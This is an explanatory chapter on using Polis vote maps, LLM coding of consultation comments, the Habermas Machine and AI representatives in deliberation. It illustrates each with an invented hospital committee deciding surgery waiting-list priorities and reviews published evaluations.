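Polis treats each row as a point in a space with one dimension per statement. It reduces that space to two dimensions with principal component analysis, which finds the plane closest to all the points. The analysis first subtracts each column's average from its entries. Everyone voted for two weeks' notice, so that column becomes all zeros and has no effect on the map. The direction along which people differ most runs from the surgeons and manager at one end to the family doctor and Patient 1 at the other, and accounts for 87% of the variation.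 The second direction accounts for the other 13%, mostly because of Patient 2. Two dimensions capture all the variation in this example because the votes on date order and on poorer areas are exact opposites, but they would miss a lot with a hundred statements.

The software then groups people so that each is as close as possible to the centre of their own group. Three groups would fit the committee perfectly, with Patient 2 alone in one of them. But Gelauff found in *It Takes Three to Converse* (2026) that the code allows two groups, plus one for every twelve points on the map, up to five in total, so six people can form only two. Patient 2 is 2 units from the surgeons and 2.8 from the family doctor, so he joins the surgeons and the manager, although he rejects their view that lasting damage outranks pain. Grossi's *Computational Challenges in Scaling Democratic Deliberation* (2026) warns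 that some people may, like Patient 2, end up in a cluster whose centre is far from them. It also notes that principal component analysis was not designed for agree-or-disagree data.

Finally, Polis identifies statements that people in every group are likely to approve, which *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) calls "group informed consensus". Date order has four votes out of six but none from the family doctor's group, so it does not qualify. Two weeks' notice qualifies and could go into a shared statement later.

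#### A cluster is not a shared value

Four people on the committee voted for date order, possibly for four different reasons. Perhaps the surgeons find it easy to defend to patients, while the manager thinks queuing is fair. Patient 2, whose card was about people who have given up complaining, likes date order because nobody can move up by phoning the hospital. If someone showed him a rule that protected quiet patients better, he would drop date order at once, but the manager would not. Although they voted the same way, date order is a means objective for him and a fundamental objective for her.

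People can also vote unanimously for different reasons. The manager might want two weeks' notice because it would cut cancellations, and Patient 1 because not knowing is distressing. They would disagree once longer notice left some operating slots empty.

A map of votes is therefore more useful for deciding whom to question than for listing objectives. *Bridging Voting and Deliberation with Algorithms* (2025) describes a consultation by vTaiwan, a civic group, that used a map this way. In December 2024, 104 people voted on Polis, and 44 came to a workshop in Taipei three days after voting closed. Moderators invited people from different opinion groups to explain their reasoning. Some workshop participants had never voted, so the map did not include them.

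#### How the software shapes the map

Gelauff collected the votes from 119 Polis conversations, with a median of 332 participants and 128 statements. Polis reported only two groups in about three quarters of them. Gelauff was able to recalculate the number of groups from the final votes in 112 conversations. His number matched the reported one in 70 of these and was usually higher in the rest. The numbers differ because Polis starts each update from the previous one, so its result depends partly on the order in which votes arrive. Gelauff does not claim that his numbers are better, but a report that residents fall into two groups may partly reflect how the software works.

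Polis also chooses which statement each person sees next, with a formula that sets the odds:

```
importance = (1 − p) × (E + 1) × a
priority   = [importance × (1 + 8 × 2^(−S/5))]²
```

Here *a* and *p* are roughly the shares of people who agreed and passed, *E* is the statement's distance from the centre of the map, and *S* is the number of responses so far. The second bracket favours new statements. Agreement raises the priority and disagreement doesn't, so a statement with ten agree votes gets 121 times the priority of one with ten disagree votes if *E* is the same. An objective that only a few people hold could therefore get very little exposure. (Between March 2025 and July 2026, a bug gave all statements about equal odds.)

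In the median open-ended conversation, moderators rejected 30% of submitted statements before most people saw them, and participants got no notice. These conversations also had so many statements that the median participant voted on only 15% of those available. A small committee can avoid most of these problems by having everyone vote on every statement and reading the table of votes directly instead of using the two-dimensional map, which adds very little with six people.

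### Coding what people wrote

Votes leave out reasons, so the other main approach is to work from people's own words. In a process called coding, researchers attach short labels to passages and then group the labels into themes. Language models can now do this in minutes. Talk to the City, from the AI Objectives Institute, groups comments into clusters and lets users question a chatbot about the viewpoints. McKenzie's *Scaling Deliberation @ Intelligent Cooperation Workshop* argues for such tools because preferences change and are hard to add up, while discussing reasons can bring out the values beneath them.

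In early 2025, Bowling Green, Kentucky, combined votes on Polis with automated coding to gather ideas for a 25-year plan. The public report, *We Asked. You answered*, counts 7,890 residents and 1,034,868 votes over 33 days. Afterwards, according to Apolitical's *Using AI to make sense of nearly 8000 residents' ideas*, a tool called Sensemaker sorted 3,940 ideas by theme and measured how much agreement each one had. Jigsaw, a unit of Google, built Sensemaker on Google's Gemini model. Warren County's *BG2050 Strategic Plan* (2026) says the result had 12 topics and 70 subtopics.

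A list of topics doesn't show what people's objectives are. The report's section on infrastructure and transportation covers roads, bicycle paths, public transport and parking, but one resident may want more parking and another less. The agreement scores partly make up for this by showing which specific ideas people supported, though they don't show whether someone who wants better roads cares about safety, time or business.

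Moderation may also have removed some reasons before the coding began. Horowitz (2025), in *BG 2050*, reported in the campaign's final week that residents had submitted about 5,500 statements, and that nearly 3,500 remained after moderators removed the others, mainly for redundancy. Removing duplicates makes voting manageable, but people can make the same request for different reasons. If a carer asks the hospital for more notice to avoid losing pay, and a patient asks for it to feel less anxious, a moderator who deletes one of the requests may also delete an objective.

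#### Asking for values and tensions

A model has to be asked specifically for values to extract them instead of topics. In a bachelor's thesis at Delft, *Extracting Value, Value Tension, and Points of Agreement From Deliberation*, Singh (2026) tested how well three small models could find values, tensions between values, and points that several speakers endorsed in six invented transcripts about public safety. The best combination of model and prompt scored 0.576 on F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that falls when a coder misses items or adds wrong ones. Two human coders scored 0.5 against each other.

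The model Singh used while refining the prompts repeatedly mistook one person's inner conflict for a tension in the discussion, reported consensus where only one person had spoken, and listed values with no basis in the transcript. In the last round it scored 0.46 on values but only 0.17 on tensions. Newer and larger models would surely do better, but the low agreement between the two people suggests that part of the difficulty lies in the task itself.

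A committee could reduce these errors by asking the model to fill in a row for each passage, with the speaker, the exact quotation, what the speaker wants more or less of, and whether they gave a reason. The model should be allowed to enter "unclear". The entry for a tension should name the people on each side, or record that one person is torn between the two sides.

Even then, one word can stand for two values. A model coding the committee's first meeting could easily put the manager and the family doctor together under "fairness", although the manager wanted a queue and the doctor wanted to correct for poverty. *Designing an Auditable LLM-Supported Workflow for Qualitative Thematic Analysis* (2026) offers some evidence that models tend to merge themes like this, since its AI produced fewer and much larger themes than a human analyst did. Before accepting a theme, the committee can take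 two quotations from it and ask whether the same change to the waiting list would satisfy both speakers.

### How often AI summaries get it wrong

The largest recent test is of Consult, a tool that the British government's Incubator for AI built for public consultations. Consult proposes a list of themes, officials edit the list, and a language model assigns the themes to each response. In the Incubator's *Consult Evaluation* (2025), 125 reviewers checked 87,738 responses to a consultation on disability benefits and employment support. In the main phase, they left 73% of the responses as Consult had coded them, and its F1 score against a reviewer was 0.816. Two reviewers who coded the same responses scored 0.710 against each other. *Processing consultation responses to support policymaking* reports an F1 score of 0.76 for Consult on a Scottish consultation about cosmetic procedures, where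 reviewers left 60% of responses unchanged.

These are good results, but the comparison with people favours the tool, because the reviewers edited its answers instead of starting from a blank form. If two reviewers each corrected a different tenth of the responses, each would agree with the tool on 90% of responses but with the other reviewer on only 80%, even if every correction was right.

The kinds of error matter more to a committee looking for objectives. Reviewers added 19,047 themes and removed 6,498, so omissions were about three times as common as false additions. Over 3,000 responses (4.5%) also made a point that no theme on the list covered. The evaluation found that the AI and the reviewers ranked the themes in nearly the same order, but that comparison excluded themes that appeared in fewer than 5% of responses, which would probably include an unusual objective like the carer's.

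In other studies, error rates vary with the task. DeRegnaucourt et al. (2026) had an AI label text excerpts with codes that people had written. Of 2,352 decisions, it wrongly applied a code in 2.4% and missed one in 1.2%. Most codes presumably don't apply to most excerpts, so it would have missed a higher share of the excerpts where a code did apply. Its typical mistakes included reading too much into tone and confusing hypothetical features with ones that people had experienced. Agreement is weaker when the AI has to invent the categories itself. *LLMs for Survey Text Analysis* (2026) compared how GPT-5 and human coders grouped 903 survey responses, on an index where 1 means identical groupings and 0 means chance. The human coders scored 0.68 with each other and 0.61 with GPT-5.

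#### Whose views go missing

Written summaries are harder to score than codes. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) collected 3,000 opinions on ten public questions and had 18 models summarise them. The researchers recruited 4,500 people to write their own opinion and rate how well a summary captured it. They used those ratings to train a smaller model to score every summary against every opinion, from 0 to 1.

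The researchers gathered 1,000 more opinions on each of two questions and asked people whether their view differed from most Americans'. Summaries scored lower at representing people who said yes, by up to 0.08 on tariff policy and about 0.02 on how AI changes people's lives. For comparison, the best and worst of the 18 models differed by only 0.07 overall. The researchers also used software to find opinions with unusual content, such as a remark that AI helps someone to ferment kombucha. These scored about 0.03 to 0.04 lower than the rest. The gap was only 0.001 to 0.002 when the researchers picked opinions at random instead, so the small size of the minority groups doesn't explain the lower scores.

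The people who felt alone in their view and the people whose views were actually rare overlapped by under 10%. Many who felt alone had written something quite common, often with phrases like "I'm not sure", and most people with rare views didn't know their views were rare. A hospital that asked patients whether they feel unheard would therefore miss many of the unusual objectives.

The scoring model's scores only roughly match human ratings, with a correlation of about 0.48. The models tested are from 2025, and newer ones may leave out less. But the gap appeared across all the models tested, on both questions, when people classified themselves, so a better model may not remove it.

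### When choices and reasons conflict

Patient 2 voted for date order, but his card is about people in pain who have gone quiet. His vote alone would suggest that he cares about queuing, while his card would lead a reader to expect the opposite vote. Liscio, Siebert and colleagues (2024), in *Value Preferences Estimation and Disambiguation in Hybrid Participatory Systems*, treat such conflicts as a reason to ask the participant about them.

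The data came from the Dutch municipality of Súdwest-Fryslân, where 1,376 people took part in an online consultation on energy policy in spring 2020. Each person divided 100 points among six options, such as "inhabitants do it themselves" or large-scale generation in a few places. They could also explain their choices, and 876 of them wrote a total of 3,229 explanations. Four annotators found 18 values in these texts, and the study used the five most common.

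The simplest way to rank someone's values uses only the points they give to each option. A table records which values are relevant to which options, and each value's score is the total points the person gave to the options it is relevant to. Suppose a resident gives 60 points to "inhabitants do it themselves" and 40 to large-scale generation, but explains only the first choice and mentions only self-determination. Under the study's rules, the method then stops counting higher-ranked values that she did not mention for that option.

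| Value | Score from points alone | Score after reading her reason |
|---|---|---|
| Cost-effectiveness | 100 | 40 |
| Nature and landscape | 100 | 40 |
| Leadership | 60 | 60 |
| Cooperation | 60 | 60 |
| Self-determination | 60 | 60 |

A final rule breaks ties in favour of values that the person mentioned, so self-determination comes first, which seems right for her. Leadership and cooperation now outrank cost-effectiveness, which is odd because she mentioned none of them. This shows how much the ranking depends on the rules. Ranking by points alone did worse, though. The table marked cost-effectiveness as relevant to every option, so it came first, or tied for first, for every participant however they voted.

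To test the methods, two evaluators read people's choices and reasons and judged which of two values mattered more to each person. Where the evaluators agreed, the combined method matched them 2.64 times as often as points alone. Reasons alone did almost as well as the combination. But the evaluators agreed on only 122 of the 269 comparisons they both judged (45%), and nobody asked the participants themselves, so the result supports reading people's reasons but can't show that the rankings were right.

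Liscio and colleagues also tested which people to ask first. Their software picked the people whose points and reasons conflicted most, took the correct reading of their reasons from the annotators' labels, and learned from it. This worked no better than picking people at random. One likely cause is that the software tended to pick people whose reasons seemed to conflict with their points mainly because they had written very little. The experiment was a simulation on old data, so it did not test whether a real follow-up question helps the person who answers it.

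For a committee, that second use is the more promising one. An apparent conflict can come from a misreading of someone's answers or from a real tension in their views, so the interviewer should check the reading first. The interviewer could ask Patient 2, "You voted for date order, and you told us about people who have stopped phoning. Have we understood you correctly?" He might answer that a date list protects those people, in which case there was never a conflict, and the committee has learned that he supports date order as a means of protecting them. Or he might realise that date order would leave a quiet patient in severe pain at the bottom of the list, and change his vote. The committee should record both the question and the answer. It should not assume that a stated reason always reflects someone's values better than their choice does, because people can give a respectable reason for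 a choice they made on other grounds.

### Checking the map with the people on it

The members should correct the map before the meeting ends, and preferably before anyone has calculated which rule it favours, so that they have less reason to correct it strategically. The chair can ask each person whether the map states their view correctly, leaves out anything they said, or groups them with someone they disagree with. Patient 2, for example, would object to being grouped with the surgeons. Someone should also ask the quieter members privately, because their silence when shown a finished-looking chart is weak evidence that they agree with it.

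Each entry on the map should also link to a quotation and its speaker. *Public Perceptions of Public Participation in Local Government* (2026) describes VoicesView, a tool that summarises comments from city council meetings. Its summaries cite the comments, and users can watch video of the speaker making each one. Such links let people catch a summary that distorts a remark, and they also matter when a committee has to justify its decision in public. However, they don't reveal remarks that the summary left out. VoicesView summarises only the ten comments it retrieves on an issue, so a reader who checked every citation would still miss any others.

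Comparing two independent codings catches some of these omissions. In Singh's study, one coder found 43 items in the test transcripts that the other had missed, and after discussion the two kept 86% of them. But the codings have to be independent. In the survey study, GPT-5's repeated codings agreed with each other (0.76) more than different people's codings did, so running one model twice would mostly miss the same items. *Beyond the Townhall* (2026), on urban planning, used a fuller procedure. Researchers settled the list of codes with help from a language model, two Claude models applied it, a third model resolved their differences, and two of the researchers independently reviewed the results. The researchers used disagreement between human coders to find and repair badly defined categories. If the hospital's coders kept disagreeing about what belongs under "urgent", that would be a reason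 to split the category.

Finally, someone should check whether the map covers the comments. With 600 comments, the committee could draw 100 at random and look for each one's point on the map. Even if all 100 appear, the map could still plausibly omit the points of 3% of commenters, or about 18 people. The sample should therefore also include some comments chosen on purpose, such as those that software finds least like the others, those from people who say few share their view, and all those in the pile that did not fit.

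## Drafting shared statements without losing dissent

The hospital committee's members have now corrected the map of their views. All six want patients to have two weeks' notice of surgery, but they disagree about whether lasting damage outranks pain. They need wording they can adopt so that the hospital has something to act on. If a surgeon writes the first draft, the others will probably spend the meeting amending the surgeon's terms, and a tired minority may accept a sentence that omits its view. An AI mediator can draft from everyone's words at once. The best-tested one is the Habermas Machine, which Google DeepMind researchers named after Jürgen Habermas, a philosopher who held that agreement emerges when people deliberate under ideal conditions.

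### How the Habermas Machine works

*AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) describes a procedure for groups of about five that takes roughly 15 minutes per question.

1. Each member privately writes a short opinion with reasons. The average length was 65 words.
2. A language model writes many candidate statements, perhaps 32, that combine the opinions in different ways.
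3. A second model reads one member's opinion and predicts how strongly that member would agree with each candidate. It repeats this for every member, which produces a predicted ranking for each.
4. The system uses these rankings to hold a simulated election. The voting rule compares candidates two at a time and keeps near-identical candidates from splitting the vote.
5. Members see four winners from separate runs and rank them. The same rule then picks the group's statement.
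6. Each member privately writes a critique of that statement.
7. The system drafts again from the opinions, the first statement and the critiques. Members rank the new versions, then choose between the first statement and the revised one.

The members never talk to each other. Mediators call this caucus mediation, because the mediator meets each party separately. The researchers tested the system with parts removed and found that the simulated election contributed most to how strongly groups endorsed the statements.

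### The 2024 experiments

The study's 5,734 British adults discussed questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. To compare the machine with human mediators, the researchers formed 75 groups of six and trained one member of each as a mediator, who earned a generous bonus for every statement the group preferred. Participants preferred the machine's statement 56% of the time. The mediators were not professionals, however, and had no critiques to work from. Outside raters found the machine's statements clearer and more informative, but their ratings showed no reliable difference in whether the two kinds of statement included the minority's view.

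The critiques seem to have helped. In three further samples, participants preferred the revised statement to the first one 64% to 68% of the time. To test whether they preferred it only because they had put work into it, the researchers had the system write some second-round statements without the critiques. Groups ranked these below the statements that used the critiques.

To measure whose opinions ended up in the text, the researchers used software to place each opinion and statement on a line from "disagree" to "agree". Minorities made up 29% of their groups on average, and their opinions had a weight of 0.29 in the first statements. After the critiques the weight was 0.36, which was more than the minorities' share of their groups. But this method only measures how far a text leans towards agreeing or disagreeing. If Patient 2 complained that a draft ignored people who have given up phoning,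 a revision slightly more favourable to patients in pain would raise the minority's weight even if it never mentioned those people.

Opinions within groups also converged. The researchers measured agreement as the gap between the shares on each side, so a group split four to one has a gap of 60 points. The gap grew by about eight points on average, and in the first sample the share of unanimous groups rose from 22.8% to 38.6%. Groups that only read each other's opinions did not converge. Majorities grew in 29% to 32% of rounds and minorities in 20% to 26%. Views also converged in rounds that the human mediator won, so the cause may be mediation in general rather than anything specific to the machine.

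A virtual citizens' assembly of 200 people, chosen to match the British population, produced a similar rise in agreement. On five of its nine questions, groups tended to shift in the same direction. For example, support for making asylum easier rose from 39% to 51%. Views on Brexit did not change.

These experiments used Chinchilla, a language model that is now several generations old, and no independent team appears to have repeated them. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed follow-up, written by several of the original researchers and new colleagues. Their opening example is the American waiting list for kidney transplants, where public consultation led to a widely praised new algorithm but took 20 years. AI mediation could be much faster, but they warn that in large groups a system that maximises endorsement might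 write "short, bland statements that say little of substance". They suggest splitting 1,000 people into 100 tables of ten, drafting a statement for each table and then merging ten tables at a time, so that people can check the text at every level. They would also let participants see and correct the system's predictions about them. People may still misstate their opinions to pull the text their way, and nobody knows whether participants would act in good faith if the result had real consequences.

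### Agreement on vague wording

Blandness can be a problem in a group of six too. Suppose the system has three drafts for the hospital. Draft A gives priority to patients at risk of lasting damage, and draft C gives priority to patients in severe pain. Draft B reads, "Patients in the greatest need should go first, and nobody should wait too long."

| Members | First choice | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
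| Two surgeons | A | B | C |
| Manager | B | A | C |
| Family doctor | B | C | A |
| Two patients | C | B | A |

B beats A and C by four votes to two each, although only two members like it best. The election has worked as it should, because B is the draft that most members can accept. But the group cannot tell from rankings whether B is a real compromise or a sentence that the surgeons and the patients interpret differently.

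Weinberg (2026), in *Realizing the Potential Gains of AI-Enabled Deliberative Democracy*, imagines the same thing on a larger scale. Participants are split over whether to fund rural clinics or urban hospitals, but the AI summary reports broad agreement on "expanding healthcare infrastructure". Flechtner (2026), in *The Deliberative Deficit*, applies the objection to the 2024 experiments. High rankings would result whether people had reasoned their way to common ground or the system had simply found wording that nobody minded, so he calls the finding "underdetermined" rather than wrong. Volpe, whose work is summarised in *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026), makes the more basic argument that Habermas himself did not want deliberation organised around reaching consensus.

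A different voting rule would only partly help. *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* (2026) proposes choosing statements that survive a proportional veto, under which, roughly, a third of the members could block the third of possible statements they like least. That would protect the patients from draft A but would not protect anyone from draft B, because people rarely veto a statement that seems to express their view.

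Tessler and colleagues, who designed the system, reply in the 2024 paper that a group statement can describe a range of opinions, and that people may endorse it as a fair account of a "settled disagreement". The 2026 assessment adds that the system could write statements of the form "the group agrees on X, but disagrees on Y". That seems right, and writing such statements would take little more than a different instruction. But the 2024 version was built to write statements people would endorse. The critique round is also a weak safeguard against vagueness, because a surgeon who takes "greatest need" to mean lasting damage has no reason to criticise a statement that uses the phrase.

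Specific wording may not reduce agreement as much as the objection assumes. Low, Duys and colleagues (2026), in *Habermolt*, describe a public platform where AI agents deliberate for absent users. They compared ten ways of producing a statement, using ten of the platform's deliberations. Two language models judged how concrete each statement was, from 1 for pure principle to 5 for a drafted policy, and whether each agent's user would prefer it to a plain AI summary.

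| Method | Judge | Preferred to the plain summary | Concreteness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents write and rank statements | GPT-5.4 mini | 62% | 2.2 |
| | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 93% | 1.5 |
| One model, told to be specific | GPT-5.4 mini | 26% | 3.9 |
| | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 87% | 2.9 |

Low and colleagues conclude that a statement cannot be both highly representative and highly concrete. The first judge's scores back this up, but in the second judge's scores, more concrete statements lost only a little support. No people rated the statements, so the size of the trade-off is still uncertain. It seems worth asking for the concrete version first and finding out who objects.

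A group can also test a draft before adopting it. In a simulation that *How to Model AI Agents as Personas?* (2026) reports, three AI personas accepted the same position for reasons that would have led them to demand conflicting things in practice. The proposed remedy is to make each party state what the agreed term requires, in actions and criteria, before anyone acts on it. On the hospital committee, each member could separately say who gets the next free slot under draft B: a man who cannot sleep for pain, or a woman whose condition may worsen. The surgeons would name the woman and Patient 2 the man. The committee could then replace draft B with this:

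> We all want patients to have two weeks' notice. We disagree about who goes first when one patient cannot sleep for pain and another may suffer lasting damage. The surgeons and the manager would put the patient at risk of damage first, and accept that the other stays in pain longer. The family doctor and the two patients in our group would sometimes put the patient in pain first, and accept a greater risk of damage to the other. Patient 2 would let the patient at risk wait two more weeks so that the one in pain can go first, but not two more months. The others have not set a limit.

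Fewer people would enjoy reading this version, but it shows the hospital which choice the committee has left open and what each answer would mean giving up.

### Agreeing on what the disagreement is about

The rewritten statement records a meta-agreement, meaning that people agree on what they disagree about but not on the answer. Flechtner's stricter notion, "meta-consensus", also requires a shared understanding of how each consideration bears on the options. Political scientists measure meta-consensus with the Deliberative Reason Index. Participants rate a few dozen considerations and rank the options before and after they deliberate. For each pair of participants, the index compares how similar their ratings are with how similar their rankings are, and it is high when the two similarities match.

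If a surgeon and Patient 2 rate the considerations and rank the rules in nearly opposite ways (a correlation of −0.8 for each), they count as perfectly consistent, although they agree on almost nothing. If the manager and Patient 2 rank the rules alike (0.9) but rate the considerations quite differently (0.1), the gap of 0.8 lowers the group's score. Flechtner suggests that such a measure could help show what the Habermas Machine's common ground consists of.

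Meta-agreement also has a practical use when the committee votes. Suppose a surgeon, the manager and Patient 2 have to choose among three rules:

- **Queue:** strict date order.
- **Damage:** patients at risk of lasting damage go ahead of the queue.
- **Damage and pain:** so do patients whose pain prevents work or sleep.

| Member | First choice | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surgeon | Damage | Damage and pain | Queue |
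| Manager | Queue | Damage | Damage and pain |
| Patient 2 | Damage and pain | Queue | Damage |

The surgeon and the manager prefer "Damage" to "Damage and pain", the surgeon and Patient 2 prefer "Damage and pain" to "Queue", and the manager and Patient 2 prefer "Queue" to "Damage". This is a majority cycle, also called a Condorcet cycle. As *Eliciting Single-Peaked Preferences Using Comparison Queries* (2014) explains, no group ranking can then match the result of every vote between two options. Whichever rule the three adopt, two of them prefer another. If the chair puts the rules to the vote in pairs, the order of the votes decides the winner.

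The cycle depends on Patient 2's second choice, which is Queue. He feels that if pain doesn't count, nobody should jump the queue. Suppose discussion leads all three to ask how many kinds of harm should move a patient up: none, one or two. Patient 2 still wants two, but he now prefers one to none, so he ranks Damage above Queue. Damage then beats both other rules by two votes to one, though nobody has changed their first choice.

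Preferences like these are single-peaked, meaning the options fit on one line and each person likes an option less the further it lies from their favourite in either direction. The economist Duncan Black showed in 1948 that such preferences always produce an option that no other option beats. *Iterative Delegations in Liquid Democracy with Restricted Preferences* (2018) restates this result.

But the way the group frames its disagreement can also decide which rule wins. Suppose Patient 2 keeps his original ranking, but the surgeon begins to fear that patients will exaggerate their pain and so ranks Queue above Damage and pain. The cycle disappears again, but this time Queue wins. An AI mediator that writes "we disagree about how many kinds of harm should count" may therefore favour one rule while sounding neutral. Before accepting that sentence, each member should check that it fits their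 second and third choices as well as their first.

Christian List, Robert Luskin, James Fishkin and Iain McLean looked for this effect in deliberative polls, where a sample of citizens answers a questionnaire, reads balanced briefings, discusses the issue, and answers again. In *Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and the Possibility of Meaningful Democracy* (2013), they calculated the largest share of participants whose rankings fitted a single line. That share tended to rise after deliberation, with larger increases on less prominent issues and among people who seemed to have deliberated effectively. Agreement about the best option did not generally increase, so growing consensus cannot explain the result. Because participants read briefings as well as talking, it is hard to tell how much the discussion contributed.

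### Disagreement among simulated people

Some designers want AI to report disagreement instead of resolving it. *KITA AI* (Mayoral-Macau, Lai and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which language models play people affected by a policy. One module chooses the personas and gives each a background and a set of values. A second runs a debate in which every objection must quote the argument it attacks, and unanswered objections stand. A proposal survives only if the debate resolves the arguments against it. A third module reports on the surviving positions from the standpoint of several value systems. If the personas do not converge, the system treats that as a result and gives the reasoning on each side.

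In the hospital example, a simulated carer might object that short notice costs her a week's pay. A committee that had never met a carer would then have a good question to ask one. But the committee could not learn from the simulation how many carers have this problem or what they would accept in return for a fixed date. Mayoral-Macau and colleagues warn against treating the output as a consultation with the population.

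When simulated people fail to converge, that is also weak evidence that real people would fail to. Flechtner reviews 1,320 discussions among groups of five AI agents on topics from real citizens' assemblies. The agents started about a third as diverse as the human participants, and they moved slightly apart while the humans moved closer together. In a smaller test, he gave agents personas based on real survey answers, which made them more diverse than the humans. These agents came to agree more about the considerations but no more about what to do, which is where agreement had grown most in the human assemblies. *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task* (2026) found that simulated groups agreed too readily on a logic puzzle and too little on the ethics of AI in hiring, though the second comparison involved only 20 people. The committee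 can use such a system to collect possible objections, but it should ask real patients whether they hold them.

### Support for a lone dissenter

Real dissenters may keep quiet, especially if the people they disagree with have power over them. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making*, tested two ways in which AI might help. They put 96 Koreans into 24 groups of four, each with three "seniors" and one "junior". The instructions steered the seniors towards safe choices and the junior towards bold ones, and the junior believed that the seniors would decide on a bonus. Each group held two 20-minute text discussions, about promoting a team leader and choosing a contractor. One discussion had no AI, and the other had one of two versions:

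- **Counterarguments:** after every eight messages, the AI questioned the majority's view.
- **Relayed messages:** the AI did the same, but the junior could also send it private messages, which it reworded and posted as its own. The seniors did not know about this feature.

The researchers expected the second version to make juniors feel safer. It did the opposite.

| Juniors' average ratings (1 to 7) | No AI | Counterarguments | Relayed messages |
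|---|---|---|---|
| Felt safe to disagree | 4.25 | 4.08 | 3.17 |
| Felt marginalised | 3.46 | 2.92 | 4.42 |
| Satisfied with the process | 3.79 | 4.92 | 2.92 |

Seniors often dismissed what the AI wrote, and one explained, "It's an AI, so I just kind of ignored it." This did not hurt the junior when the AI generated its own points, and some juniors felt less alone because they were no longer the only source of disagreement. But if the AI was relaying the junior's point, the junior watched the group ignore it and could not claim it. In both versions the AI changed the junior's experience more than the decision, since groups followed the seniors' preference about 80% of the time.

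Only 12 juniors tried each version, and they were defending a preference that the researchers had given them. The result also may not apply to the Habermas Machine, which rewords everyone's views, so no one's opinion is at a disadvantage for coming from a machine. Still, the result is a good reason not to make an AI the only way for a patient to voice disagreement with surgeons. Lee and colleagues suggest that before a group votes, the AI should ask what the members have overlooked, and each member should have to write a short reply. If the patient wants help with wording, he should be able to edit the text and choose when to send it.

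### Representatives for people who are absent

For a patient too ill to attend and reply to others, an AI representative might seem the only option. On Habermolt, an agent interviews its user and keeps a written memory of their views. It then joins deliberations by itself, where it writes an opinion for the user, proposes statements and ranks other agents' statements. The platform picks the current winner with the same voting rule as the Habermas Machine, and recalculates the result whenever an agent joins or a user corrects something.

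Agents do extend users' reach. By May 2026 the platform had 159 agents and 2,404 opinions across 140 deliberations, many of which the users had probably never heard of. But the opinions that agents wrote from memory resembled each other more (an average similarity of 0.745) than those based on an interview about the topic (0.649). In one deliberation, 36 of 54 opinions opened with the same phrase. Agents with longer memories did not write more distinctive opinions. The comparison includes only 33 opinions from topic interviews, but it suggests that when an agent has little information about its user's view on an issue, it falls back on the model's usual patterns.

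The absent people may not have revised anything. Only eight of the 91 users whose agents ran on the platform had changed an opinion that their agent submitted. The others may have been satisfied or may never have looked. When a user does change an opinion, the platform cannot distinguish a correction of the agent's mistake from a change of mind. An agent can rank a new statement above an old one, but its user has not heard the argument for the new one. Low and colleagues accept that deliberation is supposed to change people as well as count their views, but they leave open whether deliberation through agents can do this.

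The hospital could still interview the absent patient about this decision and read her answers to the committee. It should tell the committee that she has not heard the discussion. If the committee then finds an argument that might change her answers, someone should take it to her, because only she can say whether it does.

### One statement, two statements or a list of conflicts

A single statement works for points on which members still agree after each has said what the wording would mean for particular patients. Two weeks' notice may be one such point. Members can agree for different reasons, but the statement should mention those reasons if they could lead to different decisions later, for instance when longer notice leaves operating slots empty.

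Majority and minority statements, like the opinions of a divided court, make sense when the hospital has to act by a certain date and the committee has split into two camps with coherent positions. The minority should write its own text, even though a mediator's paraphrase might be smoother, so that the dissenters recognise the view as theirs and readers know that real people hold it. This format works badly when members divide differently on each issue. Patient 2 agrees with the surgeons about date order but disagrees with them about pain, so either statement would misrepresent him.

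In that case a recorded list of conflicts is more accurate. Each entry names the choice, the people on each side, what they would give up, and whether they disagree about a prediction or a priority. The hospital can't run its operating theatres from such a list, so it also needs an interim rule with a review date. The list seems the best choice for this committee for now, alongside a single statement about notice. The list's entry on damage and pain is still incomplete because the family doctor and Patient 1 have not said how much extra risk to one patient they would accept to spare another a month of pain.

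## Weighing objectives against each other

The committee's list of conflicts records who would put damage first and who would put pain first, but only Patient 2 has said how much he would give up. The others need actual consequences to compare before they can do the same. Decision analysts usually weigh objectives with an additive value model, which scores each option on every objective and combines the scores into a weighted total.

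The waiting-list case is an invented example with easy numbers. An analyst runs the hospital's AI tool at three settings and predicts what each would do. Emergency admissions among people on the list stand for the harm that waiting causes. The waiting gap is how much longer patients from poor areas wait, on average, than patients from rich ones. Staff hours are the time that clerks and nurses spend each week checking the order and changing bookings. (A real comparison would also need a measure of pain.)

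| Setting (invented) | Emergency admissions a year | Waiting gap | Staff hours a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 30 days | 20 |
| B | 50 | 10 days | 30 |
| C | 60 | 15 days | 10 |

Lower is better in every column. Morton (2017), in *Multiattribute value elicitation*, recommends looking first for a dominated option, one that another option at least matches on every objective and beats on at least one. A group that will choose a single option can drop a dominated one without discussing weights. None of these three settings is dominated. Counting wins doesn't help either, because A beats B on two objectives, B beats C on two, and C beats A on two, a kind of cycle that can also occur in committee votes.

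### The additive model

The model adds up weighted scores:

```
V(x) = Σ wᵢ vᵢ(x)
```

Here *x* is a setting, *vᵢ(x)* is its score on objective *i*, and *wᵢ* is the weight of that objective. The weights add up to 1. The simplest scoring method gives the best result in each column 1 and the worst 0, and scales the others linearly between them. Setting B's 50 admissions are halfway between 60 and 40, so B scores 0.5 on admissions. Setting C's gap of 15 days is three quarters of the way from 30 to 10, so C scores 0.75 on the gap.

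A formula like this can represent a person's preferences only if they meet certain conditions. The person must be able to rank any two options or call them equally good, and a member who considers two settings on a par can do neither. The rankings must not run in a circle. The additive form also requires preferential independence, which means that the amount of one objective a person would give up for another doesn't depend on the level of a third.

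According to the Government Analysis Function's *An Introductory Guide to Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis (MCDA)* (2024), written for British civil servants, independence has probably failed if people hesitate to compare two objectives and say "it depends" on another one. The manager might say this about staff hours. Because the same nurses do both jobs, ten extra hours a week are easy to find in a year with 40 emergency admissions but nearly impossible in a year with 60, so no single weight for staff hours would be right for both.

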